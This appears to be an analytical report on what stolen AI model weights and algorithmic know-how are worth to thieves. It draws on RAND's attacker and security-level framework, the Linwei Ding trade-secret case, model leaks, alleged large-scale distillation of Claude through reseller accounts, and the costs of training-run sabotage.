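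The best reply to all this is that developers keep training more capable models. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei accepted that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls by a factor of about 4 each year. But he said that developers respond by spending even more on smarter models, with spending growing roughly tenfold a year. Each new model therefore costs more to train than the last, even though the cost of matching it later falls.

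The record cost of a single run has grown much more slowly than his figure, at 2.4 times a year, but his argument works at that rate too. If the record run costs $500 million this year, next year's would cost $1.2 billion, and by then this year's model would cost $125 million to replace. A stolen model loses value quickly, but each new one is worth more to steal than the last. Lasting access to a developer's network would be worth far more than any one model, because a thief could copy each new model as it appeared.

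### What the weights do not contain

Weights contain the results of a developer's research, but they don't show how the developer cleaned its data, how it built its reinforcement-learning tasks or which experiments failed. At the three companies with published estimates, only a tenth to a quarter of research compute went into final runs, and much of the rest produced this kind of knowledge. A thief can run, fine-tune and distill the stolen model but would still need most of the developer's know-how to build its successor, so "functionally equivalent" overstates what the thief gets.

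That know-how can also be stolen, and some of it is very compact. In the same interview, Amodei worried that industrial spies were after algorithmic secrets, including "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He did not explain the figure, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible:

value of an insight per year = share of cost saved × yearly spending it applies to

A technique that saves 10% on $1 billion of training is worth $100 million. If it speeds up experiments as well as final runs, a much smaller improvement saves as much. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so a 1.7% saving on that would have been worth $100 million.

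The same insight is worth far less to a small company. MiniMax spent roughly $140 million on research compute in a year, so a 10% reduction would have saved it $14 million. An algorithmic insight is therefore a more sensible target for a large competitor, or for a government that supports a whole industry, than for a group with a few dozen chips. Stolen weights, by contrast, are usually most useful to a thief who could not have trained the model.

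A stolen model becomes outdated when a better one appears, but a good technique can often be used to train the better model too. The technique keeps its value until competitors discover it themselves or hear about it, which may not take long. Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI introducing its first.

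### Four kinds of thief

Training cost matters most to a rival developer with the staff and chips to use the stolen model. But a rival that can serve a frontier model to many customers can probably train one that is only a few months behind, so the theft mainly saves time. A smaller company would gain more capability, but it would never have paid for a $500 million run, so the value of the copy depends on how much the company can earn with it. Either would find it hard to sell the model openly, because a company caught with stolen weights risks lawsuits and losing its customers. It would be safer to study the weights or distill from them in secret.

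A criminal who wants to sell the weights needs a buyer with enough chips to run them. The first buyer can resell the file as easily as the thief, so the price is likely to drop quickly. The app study found an early version of this problem in 60 cases where several apps shared a single model licence. An extortionist doesn't need a buyer and can threaten to publish the weights instead. The ransom would depend on how much the developer expects to lose from publication and whether it trusts the criminal to delete the copy. Training cost has little effect on either, although news reports of a high training cost may attract criminals.

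For a state short of chips, the time saved by stealing weights is a better measure of their worth than the dollar cost of training. With 20,000 chips comparable to the H100, a state would need about 17 months to repeat Grok 4's training run, by which time the model would be out of date. Ord adds that training works much better on chips in one place, while inference can be spread across many locations. Stolen weights would therefore let a state use scattered or smuggled chips that could not have trained the model together.

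Because of the shortage, the state could run the copy for a few important purposes, such as cyber operations or weapons research, but not for its whole economy. Rodriguez and Harris asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once newer ones appear. He thought this mattered in competition between countries, though even there a theft might give the attacker years of advantage.

Nevo was more worried about people who want to use a model to do something terrible, and he thought the model's age hardly mattered to them. If a model can help make a biological weapon, it can still do so after the developer releases a better model. A thief who runs the weights on their own chips also avoids the developer's monitoring and can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. For such a thief, the value of the weights depends on what the model can do, whether it cost $5 million or $500 million to train.

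Cost matters to such a group mainly because it prevents them from training the model themselves. If matching a $500 million model gets four times cheaper each year, the cost takes about four and a half years to fall to $1 million. If it gets thirteen times cheaper each year, that takes less than two and a half years. Long before then, an open-weight model may have the same capability, making theft unnecessary. Theft is therefore most dangerous while only closed models have the harmful capability.

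### Why a company's revenue is not the price of its weights

A thief who copied Claude would not receive Anthropic's revenue, which was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Besides the model itself, customers pay for a reliable service, technical support and a supplier that their lawyers will accept. Valuing stolen weights by the developer's revenue or stock market value, as some people do, therefore overstates what they are worth to a thief.

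A company's stock-market value depends even less on one set of weights, because investors are mostly paying for profits from models that don't exist yet. If the current model faces serious open-weight competitors within months, it can account for only a small part of a valuation based on many years of earnings. Moonshot gives its weights away and still sells access to its models, so having a company's weights is not the same as having its business.

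Revenue is more useful for estimating what the developer could lose. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of revenue was only about 15% of its sales. If someone published its weights and other companies could host the model freely, those companies would have plenty of room to undercut its prices. But most legitimate companies would not host stolen weights, and Anthropic could release a better model within months. Anthropic would therefore lose part of its margin until the next release and have to pay to secure its systems and reassure its customers. The total could still be billions of dollars, even if the thief earned nothing.

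## What security experts say about who would attack

A thief who cared only about money would compare the value of the weights with the cost of stealing them and the chance of success. There is almost no public data on that cost or chance, so the usual substitute is RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, which relies largely on expert judgement.

### How RAND arrived at its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND also searched academic papers, commercial security reports and press accounts for real cases. It held workshops where the experts could argue in person.

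The researchers listed 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They asked how feasible each was for five kinds of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, then showed the experts provisional scores and invited corrections. Most experts commented on less than half of the list, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of single scores. The published scores are therefore rough averages, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. RAND disregarded an expert's opinion that something was infeasible if attackers of that kind had already done it.

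Each of these scores estimates the chance that a single operation would complete one step, and a theft may take several, so a score is not the probability of a theft. If an operation needed four steps with a 50% chance each, it would succeed about 6% of the time. RAND also assumed the most capable attacker in each category and an average technology company with only basic protection, so the scores are probably too high for a well-defended developer.

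RAND nevertheless thinks it may have underestimated the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim. The experts also disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers, so the scores for states are the least certain.

### Five kinds of attacker

A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same five categories and reprints their definitions:

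| Category | Examples | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hobbyist hackers | one person, several days | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | individual professional hackers | one person, several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | ten people, several months | up to $1 million |
| 4 | routine operations by leading state groups | 100 people, one year | up to $10 million |
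| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion |

The budgets are part of how the categories are defined and are not based on what real operations spent. They also leave out much of what an attacker needs. A budget of $10 million for 100 people is $100,000 each, which would barely cover a year's pay in a rich country. From the second category upwards, attackers already own tools and infrastructure, and states can also use their legal powers and communications networks. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack overstates what a state pays to carry it out, because states reuse their tools many times.

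Insiders don't fit the scale well, since an employee who already has access might spend almost nothing on an attack. RAND puts them in the third category because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against criminal groups.

RAND cites public figures for state spending on cyber operations: the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 to $800 million a year. According to the definitions, the most capable states can run more than 100 fourth-category operations a year. A single fifth-category operation could cost more than North Korea's alleged annual spending.

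### When an attempt would pay for itself

An attempt breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the value of the prize:

chance needed = cost of the operation ÷ value of success

The table values a successful attack at the cost of replacing the model. For a model like Grok 4, it uses the cost of the final training run, the cost of matching the model a year later if costs fall fourfold, and the cost of the computation behind Kimi K2.5, its open-weight counterpart.

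| Budget | New model, $500 million | One year later, $125 million | Cheap equivalent, $9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 900 |
| $1 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 9 |
| $10 million | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 12 | never pays |
| $1 billion | never pays | never pays | never pays |

If a stolen model is valued at its training cost, a hobbyist would apparently profit from an attack with a one in 500,000 chance of success, but the model is worth far less to someone who would never have paid to train it. Training cost is a better measure of its value to a rival company or a state that would otherwise have trained a similar model. For such a thief, a $10 million operation against a new model looks attractive even if it will probably fail.

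The age of the model can reverse that result. A $10 million theft would need a 13% chance of success to break even against the $78 million that RAND quoted for training GPT-4. By the time of the report, matching GPT-4 would have cost only about $7 million, so the same theft would have lost money even if it were certain to succeed.

The cost of the final run is probably too narrow a measure of what the $1 billion operation could gain, because someone without the developer's know-how might also have to repeat much of its research. If the shares estimated for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax apply, a $500 million run could have $2 to $5 billion of research compute behind it, including the run itself. A $1 billion operation would need a 20 to 50% chance of success to break even against that total. Those are demanding odds, and the total is close to an upper limit, since a follower can usually skip many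 experiments. A state that mounted such an operation would more likely be seeking military or intelligence advantages, which have no market price.

The chance of success matters as much as the prize because the two are multiplied:

expected gain = chance of success × value − cost of the operation

A $10 million operation with a 10% chance of winning $500 million has an expected gain of $40 million. If better security cuts the chance to 1%, the operation has an expected loss of $5 million. A tenfold fall in the model's replacement cost would have the same effect, but the developer has more control over its security than over its competitors' progress. The developer also has to defend against every group that might try. If 100 groups each had an independent 1% chance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

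Governments can reduce the expected gain from theft by punishing thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that the United States commit to responses such as sanctions if a state steals weights or sabotages AI infrastructure. If the operation with the $40 million expected gain also carried a 50% chance of a $100 million penalty, the thief would expect to lose $10 million. But the threat works only if attackers believe it, and Gekker and colleagues note that the government finds it harder to prove publicly who was responsible than to find out. They also warn that declaring AI systems strategic assets could advertise both their value and their vulnerability.

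### Five levels of protection

RAND defines a security level to match each category of attacker. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 adds protection against criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 adds protection against most routine state operations. RAND is more cautious about level 5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

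The levels are cumulative. At level 2, the developer keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops. At level 3, few people have access, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. At level 4, the developer isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. If that limit were one megabyte per second, copying out a file the size of Kimi K3's would take 18 days.

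RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams and stresses that they are not a complete standard. A company can't use its training costs to determine which level it needs, because that depends on which attackers it wants to keep out.

### Why know-how is harder to protect

Limits on data transfer do little to protect algorithmic insights, some of which fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop on these insights in May 2025, which ten experts attended in person and ten joined remotely. The participants observed that even a breakthrough as important as the transformer's central mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

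A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Many engineers need to know a technique to use it, and outsiders can infer some techniques from how the finished model behaves. More valuable insights are also no easier to protect. A small trick that improves every future model is easy to remember, which makes it easier to steal than a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

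The experts thought that several routes to this knowledge were open even to amateurs, because they depend more on mistakes by the defender's staff than on the attacker's skill. They were most concerned about people, including employees who accidentally give something away at a conference. According to the methods chapter, each expert rated a route only as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means the experts agreed that a route was feasible, but it doesn't measure how often the route would work.

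The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know all of it. The first two levels of protection for insights cost little and resemble ordinary good practice. At level 3, the restrictions begin to interfere with daily work. Level 4 sets strict rules on foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships, and limits remote work to approved places. Level 5 bans remote work on protected insights and includes living quarters on site. It also bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is a serious handicap in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

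The participants mostly agreed that strong protection against states was needed and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to developers and do not estimate what the theft of any given insight would cost.

If security rules made Anthropic's research and internal work 10% less productive, the company would lose roughly $1.2 billion a year at its spending rate in the first half of 2026, equivalent to twelve of Amodei's "$100 million secrets". The 10% is invented, and the rules could still be worthwhile because they would protect all of the company's insights at once. But to justify such a loss, a developer would need to believe that theft was quite likely, or that it would do harm beyond the loss of money.

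Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while the shielded buildings and staff vetting needed for level 5 can take years to set up, so a company that starts now is protecting ideas it has not had yet. A company may also protect its weights more strongly than its know-how, for instance at level 4 rather than level 2, if it considers the weights the more likely target.

### How much depends on the cost of training

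RAND's 2024 report cites the training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to help explain why it focuses on weights. It does not use those costs in its attacker categories, feasibility scores or security levels, so a developer would need the same protection against the same attacker even if GPT-4 had cost a tenth as much. Training costs are relevant mainly to the first of RAND's two reasons for that protection, which are to safeguard intellectual property and to keep stolen models from threatening national security or public safety.

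Later documents give higher figures, partly because they count different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Gekker and colleagues write repeatedly that model weights represent "billions of dollars" of research and development. That exceeds every public estimate for a final training run, but it is plausible for the research behind a frontier model.

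Their case for strong security doesn't depend on the figure. They argue that frontier models may give states military and economic advantages, and that foreign intelligence services are already trying to gain access to American AI. They also propose public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Public funding makes sense because a stolen model could harm people who have no stake in the company, whereas the developer already has good reason to pay for protection against its own financial losses.

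Sella Nevo is an author of both RAND studies and a senior author of the agenda, and several colleagues worked on two of the three, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, and a fourth co-founded a firm that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They acknowledge in a disclosure statement that some of the recommendations could expand the market for these services, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this in mind. The conflict is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell such services, though it doesn't make the threat less real.

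### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors about many of the same attackers in its registration statement. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company lists states, state-sponsored groups and insiders among those who might gain unauthorised access to its models and other intellectual property. It also says that people could apply for jobs under false identities to reach proprietary information, and that outsiders could pressure employees to hand over sensitive data.

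These warnings are partly routine, because the law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose what might harm the investment. Leaving out a risk can expose them to lawsuits, while listing an unlikely one has almost no downside. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate.

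Anthropic's list is nonetheless unusually long, filling 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Much of the extra length probably comes from the dangers of AI itself, such as misuse and models acting on their own, so the page count is poor evidence about theft. The warning about false identities is more informative because it describes a specific way to gain access that RAND's experts also took seriously, but it doesn't indicate how likely such an attempt is or what it would cost the company.

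## Recorded thefts, leaks and large-scale copying

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. If rising training costs attract thieves to weights, cases should eventually become public. The best-documented cases of 2026 concern chip designs and the text that models produce. Two well-known leaks put language models' weights on the internet, but in both cases someone gave the files away.

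### Two leaks that made nobody rich

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, free of charge to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights for free. Training the largest version took about a million GPU-hours on A100s, which comes to about $1.5 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour. In July 2023, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

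In January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a model made by the French developer Mistral to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. There is no sign that anyone asked for money.

Mistral's customer and the researchers Meta had approved all had permission to hold the files, so nobody had to break into a developer's network. A higher training cost probably would not have made either leak more likely, since the leakers weren't trying to sell anything.

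### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The most detailed public record of an AI theft comes from a criminal trial. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 of them in just under a year.

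The files described the computers on which Google trains its models. They included internal specifications of its TPU chips, designs for the machines that hold them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Others covered Google's GPU systems and a custom network card, but none of the secrets were model weights.

This is only weak evidence that thieves prefer know-how, because Ding took what his job allowed him to see. Google limited access to these documents to employees who needed them, and he was one. The documents were also easy to move. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, a method that would not work for a terabyte of weights.

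Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. It paid 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, arranged an investment in return for 7% of the company. Ding circulated a company document that mentioned his experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

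Know-how of this kind is valuable mainly to someone who has a cluster. On the hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips, a 90-day run cost $68 million at 35% utilisation, and the same computation would cost about $79 million at 30%. Software that raised utilisation from 30% to 35% would therefore save about $11 million per run, or about $45 million a year if the cluster never stood idle. A start-up with seed money could benefit from it only by raising far more capital or by selling the software to someone with the chips.

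### Nineteen months before Google noticed

Google had most of the defences one would expect. It logged file transfers, ran software to catch data leaving its network, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Ding got around the last check by asking a colleague to scan Ding's badge while Ding was in China.

The monitoring caught a new upload in December 2023. Ding told a Google investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. His resignation was dated 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

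Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the main uploads, the first made 19 months earlier and the last nearly eight months earlier. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

So one of the world's most capable technology companies had records of the theft for over a year and a half without recognising it. A thief who gave the files to a foreign buyer and kept his job would not have appeared on a stage in Beijing and might never have been caught.

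### The verdict, and what it implies about value

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The 2025 indictment raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. The government counted 105 of the stolen documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

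An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

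The theft convictions stood. Each carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, compared with 15 years and $5 million for espionage, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). Ding's lawyers replied that the government was relying on speculative evidence.

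On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months and ordered him to pay Google's losses of more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. That report puts his fine at $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

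The payment to Google is a poor measure of what the secrets were worth, though it is the closest thing to an official price in the reported sentence. Courts base restitution on losses a victim can prove, and Google still had its designs and customers. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for the offence. Federal guidelines lengthen that range as the financial loss grows, so the low range suggests the court attributed little measurable loss to the theft. Google's designs could still have been worth millions to a company with enough chips to use them.

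Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that in October, after the trial, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions on investors could deter theft more than a short prison sentence does, because they affect the people who would finance companies like Zhisuan. But these sanctions came almost three years after MiraclePlus invested, which weakens the threat.

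### Copying Claude through ordinary accounts

In distillation, the copier needs only a model's answers, which the developer sells. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting such answers on a large scale, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Together they allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

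| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, graded answers and replies that avoid censored topics |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. The resellers run networks of accounts that spread requests across Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

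The companies used some of the answers as finished examples for a new model to imitate. DeepSeek allegedly also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a given answer, and to grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so Claude would have done work that otherwise requires human experts or a separately trained grading model.

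Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax could have kept using the old model but evidently thought the new one was worth an immediate switch, which fits the estimates of how quickly a model loses value. The switch also shows an advantage of copying through an account over stealing a file, because an account gives access to each new model on the day it is released.

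These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. But its post includes no logs that outsiders could check. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

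A year earlier, OpenAI had told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Its accusation makes it more credible that the practice occurs, but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers. People also disagree about how serious the offence is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, places the accusations within a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models.

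Anthropic also claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The volume makes this plausible for MiniMax, whose 13 million exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek would have obtained only about 1.2 billion tokens. That is less than a third of the 4 billion that are enough to distill its reasoning model R1, and far less than the 33 trillion on which it pre-trained V4. Either DeepSeek got much more out of each exchange, for instance through the grading, or Anthropic detected only part of its traffic, or distillation from Claude contributed little to its models.

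### What 13 million exchanges would cost

Developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

cost = exchanges × (tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written)

Around the time of the report, Anthropic's list prices for its mid-range Sonnet models were $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. For Opus 4.5, its flagship of late 2025, they were $5 and $25. Anthropic hasn't said which models the companies used or how long the exchanges were. Epoch AI's figure of 100 billion tokens, spread over 13 million exchanges, comes to about 7,700 tokens per exchange. Programming tasks also require the model to read a lot of existing code, so the middle row of this table assumes it read 20,000 tokens per exchange. The other two rows are guesses at how far off that assumption could be.

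| Length of an average exchange | At Sonnet prices | At Opus 4.5 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens read, 1,000 written | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| 20,000 read, 7,700 written | $2.3 million | $3.8 million |
| 50,000 read, 15,000 written | $4.9 million | $8.1 million |

The actual cost may have been lower, because Anthropic gives discounts when a model reads the same text repeatedly, and it says that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, where access can be cheaper or free. But resellers add a margin. For DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the middle assumption gives $26,000 to $44,000, less than one engineer's yearly salary in many countries.

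Even the highest figure in the table is under 2% of the $500 million that Grok 4's final run cost. The middle estimates are 7 to 12% of the estimated $32 million cost of MiniMax's final runs in the year to September 2025. MiniMax could therefore have bought all this data with a small addition to its normal training budget.

The comparison with Grok 4 overstates the savings from distillation, because the copier still has to train its own model. Suppose training would cost a company $30 million without distillation and $10 million with it, a reduction in line with Epoch AI's estimate. If the queries cost another $3 million, the company spends $13 million in total and saves $17 million. It would save less if the data turned out to be poor.

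### Whether copying is cheaper than stealing

A theft can fail, so its expected price includes the failed attempts:

cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

At a 10% chance of success, a $1 million operation costs an average of $10 million per success, and a $10 million operation costs $100 million. Someone who buys answers for $3 million is almost sure to get something useful. The $1 million operation would need a one-in-three chance of success to match that cost, and it would carry a risk of prison or sanctions. For a company that Anthropic catches distilling, the main penalty is losing its accounts and having to find another reseller.

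As an insider, Ding could copy the files for almost nothing. An employee with similar access to a developer's weights might take a complete model for less than a competitor pays for the model's answers, but would have to get a terabyte of data past the monitoring and accept the personal risk.

The products also differ, because distillation mainly passes on the skills that the prompts cover. That is enough for a company that wants a competitive coding assistant, and all three accused companies already had the staff and chips to train on the answers. Distillation would be much less useful to a group that wants a dangerous ability the developer blocks in its public service, since the model would refuse to give the answers needed for training.

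The developer's losses also differ. If the copiers paid list prices, Anthropic earned a few million dollars from them. But it risks losing part of its lead, which could cost it far more if customers move to a cheaper imitation.

### Why the lack of confirmed weight thefts is weak evidence

A victim may never notice that a file was copied, because the original stays in place, and one who does notice may have reasons to keep quiet. According to *The New York Times*, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public, which learned of the breach in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models, so this was another theft of know-how.

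A small calculation shows how much one can conclude from the absence of known cases. Suppose each theft has the same independent chance of becoming public:

chance that no theft becomes public = (1 − chance that one theft becomes public)^(number of thefts)

| Chance that one theft becomes public | After one theft | After three thefts | After five thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
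| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The top row is probably closest for states, because RAND's experts think few of states' advanced attacks become public. At that rate, five successful thefts of weights would more likely than not have left no public trace. Someone who saw a 50% chance that a single such theft had happened should lower it only to 47% after hearing of none.

The bottom row is more realistic for criminals who publish or openly sell what they steal. LLaMA's leak became widely known within days. A criminal who offered a frontier model's weights to many buyers, or published them after a failed extortion, would attract at least as much attention. The lack of such cases is therefore decent evidence that thefts for quick profit have been rare or unsuccessful, even as training costs have risen. But a private sale to one buyer, or a ransom that a developer quietly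 paid, could have escaped notice.

The recorded types of copying are also the easiest to detect. Every distillation request passes through the developer's own service or a partner's, so staff can look for patterns. Ding lived in California and advertised his new company, so American investigators could find him and search his home. A foreign intelligence service that copied weights over a network would give developers and investigators neither advantage. Counting known cases therefore exaggerates how much attackers prefer answers and know-how to weights, and nobody outside the security services can estimate by how much.

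Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem an evidence dilemma, because policymakers who wait for conclusive data may act too late, while those who act early may entrench measures that don't work. Disclosure rules could help a little. American securities law requires listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, although the Attorney General can delay this on national security grounds. Anthropic came under the rule through its share sale in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private. If Anthropic reports no theft of its weights in the coming years, that will be somewhat better evidence that none has occurred than the absence of reports so far, provided the company would notice a theft.

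## What interference with a training run can cost the developer

A saboteur gets no model to use or sell, so a more expensive training run increases what the developer can lose without giving anyone a motive to attack. The motive has to come from elsewhere, such as a rival's wish to slow the developer down, an extortionist's desire for payment, an employee's grievance or a government's fear of what the model could do.

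### What a lost day costs

Suppose a run costs $500 million, about as much as Grok 4's, and lasts 100 days. Each day costs $5 million and each hour about $208,000. If the developer notices an interruption at once, it loses:

loss = (time since the last checkpoint + time to repair and restart) × cost per hour

With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an interruption wipes out 15 minutes of work on average. If restarting takes another 10 minutes, the total loss is about $87,000. With hidden corruption, the last clean checkpoint may be weeks old:

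| What happens | Time lost | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption with an automatic restart | 25 minutes | $87,000 |
| Interruption that takes a day to repair | about 1 day | $5 million |
| Corruption found after two weeks, then three days of investigation | 17 days | $85 million |
| Corruption from the first day, found at the end | 100 days | $500 million |

The last row is the worst case. If the corruption started at a random point and the developer discovered it only at the end, the average loss would be half as much, provided the developer still had a clean checkpoint from before it started. The developer could also use the chips for experiments during the investigation, so not all of that time would be wasted.

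The table leaves out the cost of a late launch. Repeating the whole run on the same cluster would delay the model by at least 100 days. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four months on average, so the delay would use up most of that lead. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $184 million a day. If we assume, for illustration, that a new model would have raised that by a tenth, each day of delay would cost the company $18 million in sales, more than three times the cost of a day's computing. For a developer with that much revenue, the delay could easily cost more than the computing needed to repeat the run.

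### How often runs fail on their own

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training job for Llama 3.1-405B stopped 466 times during 54 days of pre-training on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. GPUs and their memory caused 268 of these, and software bugs caused 54. The chips work in step, so a single failed GPU can force the whole job to restart.

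Still, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. Software handled almost all of them, and only three needed significant work by staff.

Other large runs have done as well or better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. Checkpoints that frequent would nearly eliminate the 15 minutes of lost work in the example. For its Gemini 2.5 models, Google let training continue on the remaining chips when some failed. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this cut the time lost per interruption from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds.

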